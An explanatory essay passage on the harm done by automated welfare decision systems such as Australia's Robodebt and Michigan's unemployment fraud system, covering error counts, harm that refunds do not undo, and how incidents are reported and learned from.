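The number of wrong decisions an organisation makes before it contains a fault depends on how many decisions it makes each day, how many are wrong, and how long the fault lasts. If a tool makes 1,000 decisions a day with a 1% error rate, and the office takes 30 days to stop it, then

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 30 = 300$$

people have received a wrong decision. If the office then waits for appeals, and these repair 8% of the errors, it will help 24 people and leave 276. If its logs let it find and reopen all 300 cases, it can help nearly everyone.

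Stopping the tool after 15 days would prevent 150 of the errors, as many as a reviewer would prevent by catching half of them from the first day. It would also cause no false overrides. On these figures, a fast response compares very well with prior review.

But neither agency came close to 30 days. The same tool would make about 6,700 wrong decisions over the 22 months that Michigan's system ran. Waymo's cars failed in public, but a benefits office that makes ten wrong decisions a day may receive only one justified complaint about them. If it also receives ten unfounded complaints every day, its staff could easily miss the pattern for months.

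### Harm that a refund does not undo

The government can repay a wrongly collected debt, but repayment may not undo the other harm the debt caused. In the Robodebt case, Ms C told the Ombudsman's office that she had missed shifts while on the phone about her debt, lost her job from the stress, and had suicidal thoughts. Less than two weeks after she described this in an email to the minister, the department cut her debt by nearly 90%, but the reduction did not restore her job.

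In Michigan, 969 people were due hardship awards averaging $4,131 for events such as evictions and bankruptcies. The money may help someone who was evicted find another home, but it comes years after the eviction.

The latest Robodebt settlement adds claimants who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt had materially contributed to that death. Beach writes that there are many documented deaths connected with the debts. He calls the suffering immeasurable and says that no sum of money could be adequate.

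Delay can also make a reversible harm permanent. An insurer that overturns a denial on appeal can still pay for the treatment, but the patient may be sicker by then. An organisation that plans to correct its mistakes afterwards needs to know how long the people affected can wait, and its software is unlikely to contain that information.

### Whether reports of failure teach anyone

Australia began Robodebt in July 2015. A month later, Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings. Michigan explained publicly in May 2017 that averaged wages had caused most of the errors in its investigators' cases, but Australia kept averaging for another two and a half years. It is unclear whether any Australian official had heard of Michigan's mistake. Since Australian officials didn't act on their own tribunal's rulings, a report from Michigan might not have changed much.

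Aviation has a more deliberate way of learning from mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system to which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report errors and near misses. NASA removes names from the reports and passes on warnings about hazards. The US aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots for unintentional violations that they report promptly. People are therefore less afraid of being blamed, and they can report a danger before anyone is hurt.

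A benefits office could use something similar, because its front-line staff are often the first to hear about a fault. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia's welfare agency let these staff give feedback openly, and that managers have a process for responding to it.

The equivalent systems for AI are less developed. The OECD has published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, which gives governments and companies the same headings for what happened, who was harmed and what kind of system was involved. It separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could have. This should make reports from different countries easier to compare, but the framework does not protect a worried clerk or require an agency to change its software.

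Public databases rely heavily on news reports. The AI Incident Database lists Robodebt as a single incident and links it to press coverage such as ABC's *Centrelink's debt recovery system lacks transparency and treated some customers unfairly* (2017). Such an entry can show someone planning a debt scheme what has gone wrong before. But it is almost useless as a unit of measurement, because an error that affected 433,000 people counts the same as a chatbot's insult to one customer.

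Nobody can calculate an error rate from these systems without also knowing how many decisions the software made and how many errors went unreported. A rise in reports may mean that AI is doing more harm, that more organisations are using it, or that people have become more willing to report. Aviation's confidential reports have the same limitation, but regulators also investigate crashes and know roughly how many flights there are. Nobody keeps a comparable count of automated refusals, and Article 73 of the AI Act won't lead to one because it covers only serious incidents that somebody has noticed.

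The Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear route to a review, that agencies publish the rules their software applies, and that a public body have the power to audit such systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted 56 recommendations, fully or in principle, but promised only to consider the audit body and a new legal framework. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such failures.
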